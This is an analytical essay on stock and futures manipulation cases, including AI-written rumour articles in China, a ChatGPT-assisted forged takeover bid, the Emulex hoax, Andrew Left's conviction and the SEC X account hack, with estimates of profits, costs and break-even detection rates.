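An older case that relied on fake trading activity suggests how much persuasion adds. The SEC (2022) won judgments against China-based traders who had created a false appearance of trading in at least 3,000 thinly traded US securities. They made more than $35 million, or about $12,000 per security on average. The China Liberal insiders sold shares of a single stock worth 25,000 times that average.

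Nasdaq has since proposed extra requirements for new listings of companies that operate in China, after reviewing trading for signs of these schemes, according to ThinkAdvisor's *DOJ Charging Two Men With Pumping Up Chinese Firm's US Shares* (2025).

### Where AI appears in these cases

The Ostin shareholders make the clearest allegation of AI use. They claim that people who clicked on sponsored Facebook and Instagram advertisements saw AI-generated videos of figures including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu and the Goldman Sachs strategist David Kostin. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has warned about the same technique, so the claim is plausible, but no court has tested it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Co-CEO of Chinese Publicly Traded Technology Company and Financial Advisor Indicted*, which summarises the criminal case, mentions the impersonation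 of real advisers but not AI.

Prosecutors do not allege AI use in the CTRL complaint or the China Liberal indictment, so any claim that chatbots ran these groups is an assumption. CTRL's promoters posted hundreds of identical comments, which suggests copying and pasting. In the China Liberal case, investigators found that people in China were using the advisers' WhatsApp accounts, but they could still have used AI to translate or draft messages.

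Sometimes AI is only part of the sales pitch. Two of the sham advisory firms that the SEC sued in November 2025 were called AI Financial Education Foundation and AI Investment Education Foundation. In another case, which was not a pump-and-dump, hundreds of small investors lost more than $15 million in fake AI stock-trading schemes, according to Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026).

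### What automating the chat groups would save

No court document gives the number of people who worked in these chat groups, but the China Liberal case allows a rough estimate. Prosecutors counted 600 US buyers. Suppose that one in five people who joined a group eventually bought. The advisers then had to keep 3,000 people interested. The two victims described in the complaint had been chatting for about 10 and 16 weeks before they were told to buy, so 90 days is a reasonable average. Suppose also that each person received ten messages a day and that each message took 30 seconds of work.

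That comes to 22,500 hours, or about 31 people working eight hours a day for 90 days. At $6 an hour, a wage within Musser's range for propaganda workers, they would cost $135,000. If AI wrote the messages and workers could check them six times as fast as they could write them, labour would cost $22,500. Generating the 2.7 million messages at a cent each would add $27,000, for a total of $49,500. A fully automated operation would cost only the $27,000.

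Saving on labour would hardly have mattered in the China Liberal scheme. The insiders made about $276 million after paying for their shares, and having people write the messages would have cost 0.05% of that. If only one person in 50 had bought shares, the groups would have needed ten times as many members and the labour would have cost $1.35 million, still less than 1% of the insiders' profit.

The cost per buyer changes more. On the first set of assumptions, persuading each buyer costs $225 by hand and $45 with full automation. If only one person in 50 buys, those figures become $2,250 and $450. At that lower success rate, a group working by hand would lose money on people who might invest only $1,000, but automation makes it worthwhile to spend weeks talking to them. Automation would not reduce what the promoters pay for advertisements, which may be their larger expense.

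Automation would also leave fewer people who know about the scheme. If AI writes the drafts and people check them, about five people can do work that would have taken 31. The organizers then have fewer accomplices to pay and supervise, and fewer who could talk to the police.

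## Market rumours and a forged takeover bid made with AI

In 2026, Chinese authorities and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) punished several people who had worked alone to try to profit from AI-written falsehoods. Most had made little or nothing. The most successful earned about 85,000 yuan, or $12,000 at seven yuan to the dollar. Another earned 173.70 yuan, about $25, and was fined 250,000 yuan.

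### The soda ash articles

Sun Zheyuan, a private investor in Chengdu, ran an account on Baijia, a publishing platform owned by the search company Baidu. On the afternoon of 28 November 2023 he posted four similar articles about a company in Inner Mongolia that produces soda ash, a chemical used to make glass. The articles claimed that a boiler failure had halted production and that repairs would take at least six months. Two evenings later he posted 13 more, claiming that an earthquake had damaged the company's factory.

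Sun had used AI tools to generate all 17 articles from rumours about the company already online. He also traded soda ash futures during this period and made about 85,000 yuan after fees. The loss of a plant would normally raise the price of soda ash, so the story would help a trader who had bought futures. The Sichuan office of the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) confiscated the profit and fined him 400,000 yuan, announcing the decision on 3 August 2026. *用AI编造“小作文”，监管出手重罚* (2026), published in 中国证券报 (*China Securities Journal*), is the fullest account. Chinese investors use the term in its headline, 小作文 ("little essays"), for online market rumours.

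AI let Sun publish the 13 earthquake articles within 42 minutes. By the next day readers had opened them 6,733 times, compared with 2,061 times for the four boiler articles. The two batches averaged 518 and 515 reads per article, so posting about three times as many articles brought about three times the reads. Two batches are too few to establish a rule, and a single article accounted for 1,749 of the first batch's reads.

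Even so, 8,794 reads is a tiny audience for a national futures market, and the articles probably did not move the price. Sun argued that they had no real effect on the market and that his profits did not come from them. The regulator replied that any profit from futures trading while a person is spreading false information counts as illegal gain, so it did not have to prove that the articles moved the price. That rule is enough to justify a penalty, but it does not show how much the articles earned him. Other people's rumours, or ordinary changes in supply and demand, may have produced much of the 85,000 yuan.

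Using AI saved him very little money. At half an hour each, writing the 17 articles by hand would have taken eight and a half hours. At $6 an hour, that is $51 of labour, about 0.4% of his profit. Another investor, Wang Yongfeng, spread a similar rumour in 2023 with even less effort. He took a published news story about the regulation of iron ore, replaced the key words with "soda ash", and was fined 200,000 yuan, according to 王 (2026), in *重罚！用AI批量编造“小作文”获利八万五，“95后”个人投资者被没收全部所得还罚款四十万元*.

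Sun's readers helped expose him. Some used the Shenzhen stock exchange's question-and-answer site to ask the company about the damage, and others reported him to the regulator's hotline. The company's lawyers wrote to him demanding that he stop. 每日经济新闻's *3年前用AI编造“小作文”获利8.5万，“95后”投资者被罚没48.5万！整治资本市场AI“小作文”就要一剑封喉* (2026) credits big-data surveillance with finding such a small profit among so many trades. Surveillance may have helped, but complaints naming the articles would have given investigators a simpler place to start. Baidu's data then linked Sun to the account, and his futures records showed how much he had made.

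### Articles written for page views

Feng Pengpeng and Ban Keke made money from a false story, and neither is reported to have traded on it. Late on 29 August 2025, Feng published a WeChat article claiming that a listed company had received large additional orders for its chips. Ban rewrote it and published a more exaggerated version the next evening. Feng earned 119.83 yuan and Ban 173.70 yuan. The sums look like advertising income or another payment for page views, although neither 王 nor the business news service Yicai's *AI生成3000字股市谣言被处罚”上热搜，监管提醒AI不是“挡箭牌* (第一财经, 2026) gives their source. In May 2026 the CSRC's Beijing office confiscated the money and fined Feng 200,000 yuan and Ban 250,000.

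The evidence of AI use in this case comes from Ban's own defence. Ban told the regulator that an AI tool had generated the text from an article already online, and that Ban had failed to check it but had not meant to mislead anyone. The regulator rejected this defence because the new version added exaggerations, and because someone who runs an account with a following should have known how it could affect the market. For the rewritten article, Ban earned 54 yuan more than Feng and was fined 50,000 yuan more.

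On 20 May 2026, a woman in Nanchong, Sichuan, posted an article of about 3,000 Chinese characters on the news app Toutiao, having generated it with a large language model. It predicted the direction of the stock market and included invented claims about stamp duty and about rules for buying and selling a share on the same day. Police concluded that she wanted income from page views and imposed an administrative penalty, according to 新华网's *网民滥用AI编造股市谣言被处罚* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua. They did not announce the size of the penalty or how much she had earned, so the break-even formula cannot be applied to her case.

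Cheap text matters much more to these writers than it did to Sun. Half an hour of writing at $6 an hour costs about 21 yuan, or 12% of Ban's income from the article. A 3,000-character piece might take three hours and cost 126 yuan, more than Feng earned. At that level of income, using a model can bring a small profit on an article that would lose money if a person wrote it. But Ban would have needed about 490 articles at the same pay to match what Sun made from futures.

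### How far the fines deter

Dividing Sun's gain by the sum of the gain and the fine gives a break-even detection rate of 85,000 ÷ 485,000, or about 17.5%. Schemes like his would therefore be profitable on average if the regulator caught fewer than about one in six. The break-even rate for Feng's article was 0.06%, or one in 1,670.

Two other Chinese cases give a sense of the sums involved. *2名证券从业人员、1名百万粉丝财经博主编造虚假信息被罚* (2026), from the financial news agency Cailian Press (财联社), reports that Lu Runkai published an AI-generated false article about tax rates and earned nothing from it. *证监会，严打！“南京路宝宝总”被罚，作案细节曝光*, from the *Securities Times* (证券时报), reports that a person surnamed Qiao posted crude jokes in July 2026 about how high shares in the company Gongjin would go, and made 8,451 yuan. Qiao's case involved no reported use of AI.

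| | Reported use of AI | Gain (yuan) | Fine (yuan) | Break-even detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | Generated 17 articles | 85,000 | 400,000 | 17.5% |
| Qiao | None | 8,451 | 200,000 | 4.1% |
| Ban | Rewrote one article, according to Ban | 173.70 | 250,000 | 0.07% |
| Feng | None | 119.83 | 200,000 | 0.06% |
| Lu | Generated one article | 0 | 200,000 | 0% |

The pattern follows largely from the law. China's Securities Law sets a fine of 200,000 to 2 million yuan for anyone who gains less than 200,000 yuan, and of one to ten times the gain for anyone who makes more. At the minimum fine, the break-even rate rises from zero for someone who gains nothing to 50% for someone who gains 200,000 yuan. Above that, it stays between 9% and 50%, depending on the multiple, however large the gain. The minimum fine therefore strongly deters people who write for page views, but is a much weaker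 deterrent to anyone with a large position. Sun was fined 4.7 times his gain under a separate futures law, and a trader who made 10 million yuan and paid the same multiple would also break even at 17.5%.

Using AI does not seem to have made the fines larger. Cailian Press reports that Ma Xingrui, who worked in the securities industry, forwarded a false message about tax rates from one WeChat group to others. She made no money but was fined 300,000 yuan, 1.5 times Lu's fine for generating and publishing an article.

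The chance of being caught can't be calculated from these figures, because nobody knows how many people were never caught. 每日经济新闻 links to a report that the CSRC dealt with 19 cases involving market rumours in 2025. If all 19 had been schemes like Sun's, the fines would have deterred them only if there were fewer than about 108 such schemes that year. For articles like Feng's, the limit would be about 32,000, or fewer than 90 a day across all of China's social media. There may be more than that, so even a fine 1,670 times the gain may not be enough to make writing for page views unprofitable. The police also punish some of these writers, as they did in Nanchong, which would raise both limits.

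Sun's break-even rate of 17.5% is probably higher than the one he faced when he began, because he could not know that he would make 85,000 yuan. If he expected to gain half that amount on average, the rate was 9.6%. However, the fine came almost three years after the profit, which made it a weaker deterrent than an immediate fine.

The chance of being caught also depends on how well the rumour works, because a rumour that visibly moves a price brings investigators sooner. The formula leaves this out by treating the chance of success and the chance of being caught as separate numbers. In July 2026, An, another poster who used no reported AI, jokingly bet that shares in Offcn Education would rise twentyfold within a year. The post topped a popular forum's rankings, and the shares opened at their maximum permitted daily rise on the next trading day. The CSRC opened a case five days after the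 post. It took four days to open a case against Qiao, whose jokes also coincided with a rise to the daily limit. Sun received notice of his case in January 2026, more than two years after his articles appeared.

An's case also weakens the idea that AI gives a rumour much of its effect. An typed a vulgar joke that reached far more people than Sun's 17 AI-written articles. An made no money from the joke but was still fined 200,000 yuan.

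### The forged bid for Touchstone Exploration

Christopher Woolcott, from south-east London, needed to deceive only the managers of Touchstone Exploration, an oil and gas producer listed in Toronto and on AIM, the London Stock Exchange's market for smaller companies. Between May and November 2024 he bought almost £70,000 of its shares in his own, his wife's and his son's names, according to Tech Times UK's *Man Used ChatGPT to Fake £154 Million Oil Company Takeover* (2026). His barrister told the court that Woolcott had lost money on the shares and wanted to recover it. Woolcott also had personal debts and problems with the tax authorities.

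He emailed Touchstone from an AOL address as "Simon Jones" of a private equity firm called Griffon Partners, claiming that malware had affected his business account. He then offered £154 million for the company, about twice its market value. To support the offer, he forged a letter from HSBC stating that an account held £217 million and that a further £100 million of credit was available. He also forged a letter from an invented solicitor at a real law firm. If the market had believed the bid, his shares could have doubled in value, for a gain of about £70,000.

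Woolcott admitted to FCA investigators that he had used ChatGPT for document templates and guidance. He downloaded logos from Google, made up the signatures, and posted the printed documents from a stationery shop. ChatGPT may have helped someone with no apparent background in takeovers produce documents in roughly the right form, but ordinary templates would have worked about as well.

The offer failed because of its terms. Touchstone's chief executive, Paul Baay, thought a cash bid at almost double the share price was "too good to be true", and better wording would not have removed that doubt. The target of a takeover bid also has a strong reason to check everything, since its directors must decide whether to recommend the bid and its advisers can ask a bank whether the money exists. A company can also spend weeks examining a letter, far longer than a trader spends on a rumour.

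Woolcott tried to overcome the doubts in person by meeting Baay at the May Fair Hotel in London. He posed as "Greg Thomas", a representative of the bidder, put on a Boston accent and said that his client was skiing in Switzerland. He pressed for Touchstone's board to announce the bid, which would have spread the false news to the whole market from a trusted source, at no cost to him. He had also joined an investors' group on the chat service Discord, where he intended to leak news of the deal. Touchstone never announced a bid, and he never made the gain.

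The FCA opened a criminal investigation in March 2025. Transaction reports led it to Woolcott's share purchases, and it also used phone records, receipts, security camera footage and evidence from searches. Investigators found that the three phone numbers his invented characters had used all belonged to one handset. Woolcott pleaded guilty on 10 September 2026 to one count of fraud and three of making a false instrument, meaning a forged document, according to the FCA's *Man pleads guilty to fraud and forgery offences relating to fake takeover*. The regulator stressed that Touchstone was not under investigation. Its statement does not mention ChatGPT, and its case did not depend on proving that AI had helped with the letters.

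On 10 November the court gave him a two-year prison sentence, suspended for two years, according to FCA's *Man sentenced over £154m fake takeover bid targeting UK-listed company* (2026). He can stay out of prison if he commits no further offence in that time and meets the court's conditions. He must also do 200 hours of community service and pay just over £4,600 in costs, according to Colliander's *Lät ChatGPT fejka miljardbud* (2026). The costs are about a fifth of Feng's fine, for a scheme that could have earned several thousand times as much.

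If the bid had one chance in ten of reaching the market, Woolcott's expected gain was £7,000. If his 200 hours of unpaid work are valued at £12 each, they and the court costs also come to about £7,000, so he would have broken even at a detection rate of roughly 50%. If the bid had one chance in a hundred of reaching the market, the break-even rate falls to about 9%. Both estimates leave out his criminal record and the risk that the judge would send him straight to prison, which would outweigh the money for most people with a job and a family.

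## Short positions and damaging claims

Mark Jakob, a 23-year-old student in California, also turned to forgery to recover a trading loss, but he needed a share price to fall. On 17 and 18 August 2000 he sold short 3,000 shares of Emulex, which made parts for computer storage networks, at an average of $80. By 24 August the price had risen above $113 and he was losing more than $97,000. That evening he sent out a false press release in Emulex's name.

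### The Emulex hoax

Jakob had until recently worked for Internet Wire, a press release distributor. According to the SEC (2000), he used an alias and a computer at his college to email his former employer an announcement supposedly from Emulex. It claimed that the SEC was investigating the company's accounting, that its chief executive had resigned, and that it would restate its latest profit as a loss.

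His old job helped him get the release past the checks. According to the US attorney in Los Angeles, the sender showed familiarity with Internet Wire's procedures and claimed in the email that the sales department had already reviewed the release (Richtmyer, 2000, *FBI nabs Emulex suspect*). The release arrived overnight, when only a few people were working (Sutel, 2000, *Internet Wire Increasing Security Following Hoax*).

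Internet Wire published the release at 9:30 a.m. on 25 August, as the New York markets opened. At 10:13 a news service ran a headline based on it. Over the next 16 minutes traders exchanged 2.3 million Emulex shares, and the price dropped from $103.94 to $43. Nasdaq halted trading at 10:29, after learning from Emulex that the release was false. Trading resumed later that day and the shares closed at $105.75.

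The shares had closed at $113.06 the day before. By the time the headline appeared, 43 minutes after the release, they had fallen about 8%, perhaps partly for other reasons. They fell another 59% from that price in the next 16 minutes, so most of the drop came after a news service repeated the release.

The fall cut Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion. That figure applies the drop in price to every share, although only about 6% of them traded in those 16 minutes. People who kept their shares had lost almost nothing by the end of the day. The SEC's *United States of America v. Mark Simeon Jakob* (2001) puts investors' actual losses at $110 million. Emulex's chief executive said few of the trades were large blocks, which suggested to him that individuals had suffered more than institutions.

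Jakob made about $241,000. He bought back the shares he had shorted for a profit of just over $54,000, or $18 a share, so he must have paid about $62 each. Minutes later he bought another 3,500 Emulex shares, which he sold on 28 August for a profit of more than $186,000. Over three-quarters of his gain came from the recovery in the share price. In a pump-and-dump the fraudster has to sell before the truth is known, but Jakob's second trade made money because the truth came out. He knew the bad news was false, so he could expect the price to rise again.

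The quality of the writing seems to have mattered little. The release carried Emulex's logo and a real contact name and telephone number, according to CNNfn (2000). But Lorry Lokey, president of the rival distributor Business Wire, told Sutel that the release had garbled wording, a headline that didn't match the text and a suspiciously sudden reversal in earnings. Lokey had a commercial reason to criticise Internet Wire, though anyone could check these faults.

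If the release took two hours to write, the labour cost $12 at $6 an hour, or 0.005% of the profit. A language model could have corrected the wording, but it could not have supplied Jakob's knowledge of how Internet Wire's night staff approved releases, which he had gained by working there. Internet Wire's chief executive afterwards promised stricter checks, especially on overnight submissions, which would have made distribution harder for the next forger without changing the cost of writing.

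Other hoaxes of the time relied on internet message boards. In 1999 a former employee of PairGain Technologies posted a fake Bloomberg news story about a takeover, and the shares rose more than 30%. In March 2000 a false earnings warning on a bulletin board coincided with a 4% fall in Lucent Technologies' shares. Lucent was a far larger company than Emulex, so its smaller fall doesn't prove that message boards were less effective.

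### What the hoax cost Jakob

FBI agents arrested Jakob on 31 August, six days after the release appeared. They had traced his email to the college, where he spent much of his time in the computer lab, and his brokerage records showed trades before and after the announcement. He pleaded guilty in December to two counts of securities fraud and one of wire fraud. On 6 August 2001 a federal judge sentenced him to 44 months in prison, according to the SEC's *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced* (2001).

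In the civil case, Jakob had to give up his $241,000 profit and the $97,000 loss he had avoided. With interest, that came to about $353,000. He also paid a civil penalty of $102,642. In the criminal case, he agreed to pay his victims more than $100 million, according to the SEC (2001), although the government had frozen only about $400,000 of his assets.

The hoax left him about $338,000 better off than if the share price had not changed. If that is the gain, the break-even detection rate depends heavily on which punishments are counted.

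| Punishment counted, beyond repaying the gain | Amount | Break-even detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty | $102,642 | 77% |
| Civil penalty and prison, at an assumed $5,000 a month | $322,642 | 51% |
| All of these and $100 million in restitution, if he could pay it | about $100.3 million | 0.3% |

Restitution would deter a rich offender almost completely, but Jakob could never have paid most of it. Prison was the punishment that could affect him regardless of his wealth.

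If Jakob had given the hoax only a 50% chance of working, the rate in the middle row would fall to 34%. His chance of being caught was probably much higher than that, because he had written to his former employer, used a computer at his own college and traded in his own account. His quick arrest also fits the Chinese cases, where investigators acted within days when a post coincided with a sharp price rise.

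### Andrew Left's tweets and trades

Jakob had to use Emulex's name because nobody would have sold shares on his word, but Andrew Left had spent years building his own reputation. Left is an activist short seller, meaning he bets against companies and then publishes criticism of them, and he ran a website and Twitter account called Citron Research. Bloomberg's *Andrew Left Found Guilty in Case That Spooked Short Sellers* (2026) attributes his following to prescient calls on the Chinese property company Evergrande in 2012 and the drug maker Valeant in 2015.

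On 1 June 2026, a Los Angeles jury convicted Andrew Left of securities fraud. Prosecutors said he made at least $21 million between March 2018 and October 2023, or roughly $310,000 a month. Levine (2026), in *Sometimes Andrew Left Was Right*, described the government's theory as essentially a pump-and-dump in reverse, although Left sometimes praised a company instead of attacking it.

The Justice Department's *Founder of Citron Research Found Guilty of Scheming to Manipulate Stock Market* describes trades that Left, Citron's founder, made in November 2018. He wrote to a portfolio manager, "Do you want to make some fast money", and asked for an argument that Nvidia's shares had fallen too far. Later that morning he took positions that would gain if Nvidia rose. He then tweeted that Citron was buying Nvidia and that "We see $165 before we see $120", when the shares were trading at about $143.64.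 In under two hours he sold everything he had bought before the tweet, at around $150 to $151, for a profit of at least $960,000. The next day the shares fell back to $144.

A follower who bought at $150.50, while Left was selling, and held until the price reached $144 lost about 4%. Left called it inconceivable that he could have moved the shares of such large companies, and a one-day rise of 5% could have had other causes. But major news outlets reported the tweet, and his orders suggest he expected a quick rise.

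Part of Left's Nvidia position was in call options that expired three days later. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price until a set date. Suppose a share trades at $144 and an option to buy it at $145 costs $2. If the share rises to $151, the option is worth at least $6, so a trader who put in $10,000 makes a profit of at least $20,000. The same $10,000 in shares would earn about $490. If the share is below $145 when the option expires, the option is worthless. Short-dated options are therefore risky for most people, but they are less risky for someone who decides when the news will appear, and they greatly increase that person's return, r, without requiring more capital.

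Left also placed orders in advance to close his positions, often at prices far from his published targets. In January 2019, according to prosecutors, he shorted the streaming company Roku and called it "uninvestible" on Twitter. He then claimed to be "watching ROKU from the side", which suggested he had no position. He made $700,000 on his short that day. On another occasion, he told CNBC viewers he had closed only a small part of a short position when he had already closed most of it.

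### The line between criticism and fraud

Jakob invented facts about Emulex, whereas the case against Left mostly concerned what he had told people about himself. Fenwick's *Criminal Conviction of Activist Short Seller Andrew Left Signals New Era* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies that short sellers target, calls it the first successful criminal prosecution of an activist short seller to focus on his trading instead of the truth of his research. Some of the companies he criticised later faced regulatory scrutiny for fraud.

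Prosecutors argued that Andrew Left's statements were half-truths. By announcing a position and a target price, he implied that he expected the price to get there and would hold his position as it did, but he concealed that he was about to trade the other way. The Miami Herald's *US jury finds investor Andrew Left guilty of securities fraud* reports their argument that the scheme worked only if small investors believed he was backing his claims with his own money. His position therefore helped make him persuasive, and a false impression of it could mislead readers even if all his facts about the company were correct.

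The government also alleged that Left, who had presented himself as independent, was paid to warn hedge funds before he published and used fake invoices to disguise the arrangement.

Left testified that he believed everything he had published and that no law set a minimum time for holding a position. Before the trial, his lawyers argued that forcing commentators to reveal their trading plans would violate their constitutional right to free speech. They also argued that readers had lost no property, since they received the shares or money they had traded for. The court rejected both arguments.

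The jury found Left guilty of running a fraudulent scheme and of 12 counts of securities fraud, and acquitted him of four counts that each concerned trades in a single company. Prosecutors had also charged him with lying to investigators, but that count was dropped just before the trial. Bloomberg Law's *Short Seller Left Seeks Mistrial Over ‘Unusual’ Courtroom Error* (2026) reports that jurors received an outdated form that still included the count, and convicted him on it. His lawyer asked for a mistrial. As of late August 2026, Left planned to appeal after his sentencing, which the judge had scheduled for 31 August. The most serious count carries up to 25 years in prison.

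An appeal could depend on how much a short seller has to disclose. Left's disclaimer said that he might trade at any time. Prosecutors argued that he knew he would and should have said so, according to Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left's Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print*. Carson Block of the short-selling firm Muddy Waters thinks the judge's instruction to the jury wrongly borrowed a rule about the documents companies file when they sell securities. His firm has nonetheless added "possibly all" to its own notice, which already told readers that it intended to begin closing "a substantial majority" of its short positions on publication.

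That wording points to a workable boundary. A short seller can bet against a company, publish sincere criticism and take the profit the same day, provided readers know the plan. Inventing facts about the company is fraud, as in Jakob's case. Under the jury's verdict, so is giving a false impression of one's own trades. Disclosure should also make the scheme less profitable, because readers who know that the author is about to buy back his shares have less reason to take a distant price target seriously.

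### Why the payoff also finances honest research

A short position can pay for investigations that nobody else has much reason to fund. Managers will not expose their own fraud, and existing shareholders lose money when someone does. A short seller who finds real evidence profits from publishing it, and the price should stay down because the claim is true. Frank Zhang, an accounting professor at Yale, told Bloomberg that the verdict would scare short sellers "into silence". Corporate executives, who have long blamed short sellers for hurting their share prices, hoped it would make them more restrained.

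Suppose a successful report earns an honest short seller $200,000 and the investigation costs $100,000. Ignoring trading losses, the short seller profits on average only if more than half of such reports succeed. Someone who makes up the accusations for $100 breaks even with one success in 2,000 attempts. If both succeed equally often, the fabricator earns an average of $99,900 more per attempt before any penalty. A $1 million penalty that the court can collect would remove that advantage if about 10% of fabrications were detected.

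Punishment helps honest research only if it falls mainly on dishonest short sellers. If the honest short seller in this example expects another $50,000 in legal costs because prosecutors might question how quickly he closed his position, his report has to succeed 75% of the time instead of 50%. He would then give up some investigations that would have exposed real fraud.

AI could reduce costs for both honest investigators and liars. A model can find inconsistencies in years of company accounts, which might save an honest investigator far more money than it saves a liar who was spending only $100. But it can also give an unknown author a long, technical report that looks like months of work. Fenwick advises companies to watch for very negative research from previously unknown or pseudonymous sources, amplified across several platforms. It also lists short positions that build up just before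 publication and are quickly bought back afterwards. These trades leave a trail in market data however the author wrote the report.

For someone in Left's position, cheap text would change very little. He sometimes published other people's commentary as his own, and he told the portfolio manager to collect the best ideas from the latest analysts' notes on Nvidia. A model could now do that in minutes. If it saved $1,000 of an analyst's time, that would be about 0.1% of what Left made on the Nvidia trade. His following moved the price, and he had begun building it years earlier with calls that proved right.

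## False news that moved prices with or without a trader behind it

Jakob and Left had both taken positions before they published. No such trader has been identified behind the fake photograph of smoke near the Pentagon that briefly pushed down the US stock market on 22 May 2023. False stories that nobody planned to trade on still help estimate the possible payoff, because anyone who had taken a position in advance would have faced the same price move and had the same few minutes or days to close it.

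### The Pentagon photograph

An AI-generated picture showed a large plume of smoke that a Facebook user claimed was near the Pentagon. Bloomberg Law's *Fake AI Photo of Pentagon Blast Went Viral, Tripped Stocks* (2023) called it possibly the first AI-generated image to move the market. Nobody knows who made it. The earliest tweet that the news agency AFP could find came from an account that promoted the QAnon conspiracy theory (The Star, *Fake image of a Pentagon explosion briefly goes viral*, 2023). Two tweets sent at 10:09 a.m. drew more than half a million views within a few hours (Business Today, *Fake image of Pentagon explosion sends jitters through stock markets*, 2023).

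Shortly after 10 a.m. the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, dropped to 0.29% below its previous close. A commentator quoted by AFP thought that automated trading programs had picked up the false report. The correction came quickly because the local authorities could see that nothing had happened. Michigan Public (2023) reported that the Pentagon's protection agency and the county fire department issued a joint denial. The fact-checker Kertscher wrote that the fire department tweeted just before 10:30 and that the building in the picture was not the Pentagon. The index recovered as word spread that the picture was a hoax.

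Some accounts made the fall sound much larger. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Image of Pentagon Explosion Caused Markets to Dip* (2023) quotes a tweet claiming that the index lost 30 points and that market value swung by $500 billion because of a fake image. With the index near 4,190, a fall of 0.29% is about 12 points, or roughly $100 billion. Even that may include ordinary trading, since it is measured from Friday's close rather than from just before the picture spread. The fact-checking site Snopes says only that the picture "may have" caused the dip.

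False news from an established source has moved the market much further. In April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones index fell by about 1% and recovered within minutes. On 7 April 2025 a false headline that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in new tariffs added more than $2 trillion to the value of US shares in about ten minutes, before the White House denied it. Tariffs also affect company profits far more than a fire outside a government building does, and the headline was close to the truth, since Trump announced a pause two days later.

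A trader who held a $1 million short position in S&P 500 futures before the Pentagon picture appeared would have earned $2,900 from the 0.29% fall by buying back at the very bottom. Half of that, $1,450, is more realistic. The trader could easily have found a seller, because $1 million is only about five contracts in a market that trades more than a million contracts a day, but would have had to buy back within a few minutes of the low.

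At those returns, a fake picture with no credible source behind it is a poor way to make money from a broad index. If it has one chance in 20 of moving the index, a trader's expected gain on $1 million is about $73. To expect $10,000, the return on the $1 million position in the earlier cost model, the trader would need to short about $138 million. An index that typically moves 1% in a day moves about 0.23% in 20 minutes through ordinary trading, so a position that large would gain or lose around $300,000 by chance in that time.

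### The false Bitcoin approval

On 9 January 2024 a post on the SEC's X account falsely announced that the regulator had approved spot Bitcoin exchange-traded funds, which hold bitcoins and trade like shares. Investors had been waiting for that decision, and the real approval came the next day (McGrath, *The SEC’s X account got hacked by a 25-year-old*, 2024). The false announcement was specific and came from the body that would make the decision.

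The conspirators got into the SEC's X account by taking over the phone number linked to it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Alabama Man Sentenced in Hack of SEC X Account*, Eric Council Jr. printed a fake identity card and used it at an AT&T store in Alabama to get a replacement SIM card for that number. He received the account's password reset codes and sent photos of them to the others, one of whom wrote the post in the name of the SEC's chairman.

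Bitcoin rose by more than $1,000, or about 2% of its price of roughly $46,700, then fell by more than $2,000 after the SEC regained control of its account and disowned the post. The rise lasted only minutes, according to CoinDesk's *Alabama Man Sentenced for Hacking SEC’s Social Media* (2025).

Council's co-conspirators paid him in bitcoin, and he admitted receiving about $50,000 for SIM swaps. Some of that may have been for other jobs, since he also admitted attempting further swaps in June 2024. The FBI arrested him that October. In May 2025 a judge sentenced him to 14 months in prison and three years of supervised release, and ordered him to give up $50,000. If each month in prison counts as a $5,000 loss, as in the calculation for Jakob, his penalty beyond giving up the money was $70,000, and his break-even detection rate was about 42%.

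Prosecutors said the hack was meant to manipulate the price of Bitcoin, but they had not named or charged any of the co-conspirators when the judge sentenced Council, according to the news site BeInCrypto. How much anyone made from trading on the false post is therefore unknown. The people who paid Council could have traded from anywhere, while he took the risk of using a false identity card in a shop.

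Someone who bought $1 million of bitcoin before the post and sold at the top would have made about $21,000. A trader who knew the post was false could also have sold short at the top and bought back after the correction, earning another $42,000. This second trade resembles Jakob's purchase of Emulex shares after his hoax drove the price down. Capturing half of both moves would have earned about $32,000 per $1 million, so the group would have needed positions of about $1.6 million to recover a payment of $50,000.

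The post was a short announcement that anyone could have written, so using AI to write it would have saved nothing. Access to an account that investors already trusted cost up to $50,000. Jakob had gotten the same kind of access for free because he had worked for the company that distributed his press release.

### The rumour that Netanyahu had died

In March 2026, during the US-Israeli war with Iran, millions of people saw claims that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead. A US-Israeli attack on 28 February had killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, so the death of another national leader did not seem far-fetched. Iran's Revolutionary Guards also claimed to have struck Netanyahu's office.

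Tuquero (2026), for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, traced how the rumour of Netanyahu's death grew. On 9 March people claimed that Iranian missiles had killed Netanyahu's brother. Two days later Netanyahu missed a military meeting, and an apparently AI-generated video showed a man who looked like him lying on rubble. On 13 March an X account called "The Kremlin" posted a forged screenshot in which the prime minister's office appeared to say it was trying to contact him. A monitoring tool counted the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" 218,580 times on six platforms between 9 and 17 March. The most-viewed post that Tuquero described, with 8.3 million views, used a genuine clip of the US Treasury secretary leaving an interview because the president wanted to see him.

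The correction took days, and many people refused to believe it. When Netanyahu gave a video press conference on 12 March, social media users claimed that he had six fingers and that the video was AI-generated. He posted new videos on 15, 16 and 17 March, and in two of them he held up his hands to show five fingers on each. Sceptics of the coffee shop video said the coffee in his cup should have spilled. One deepfake-detection company found no sign of AI in that video, while two university researchers who analysed the videos got mixed results. In the Pentagon case, a single tweet from a fire department was enough to correct the rumour. AI may therefore help a rumour more by giving people a reason to reject real pictures than by supplying fake ones, which could leave a trader more time to sell.

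In *Prediction Market Cheating Gets Creative*, a *Wall Street Journal* opinion article, Goldenberg (2026) argues that this rumour moved a betting market. The Polymarket contract on whether Netanyahu would leave office by the end of the year rose by about 15 points in a week, and about $9 million flowed into the market on 14 and 15 March. Goldenberg thinks whoever started the rumour almost certainly did not do so to trade on it, but says bettors who already held the contract could sell at a profit.

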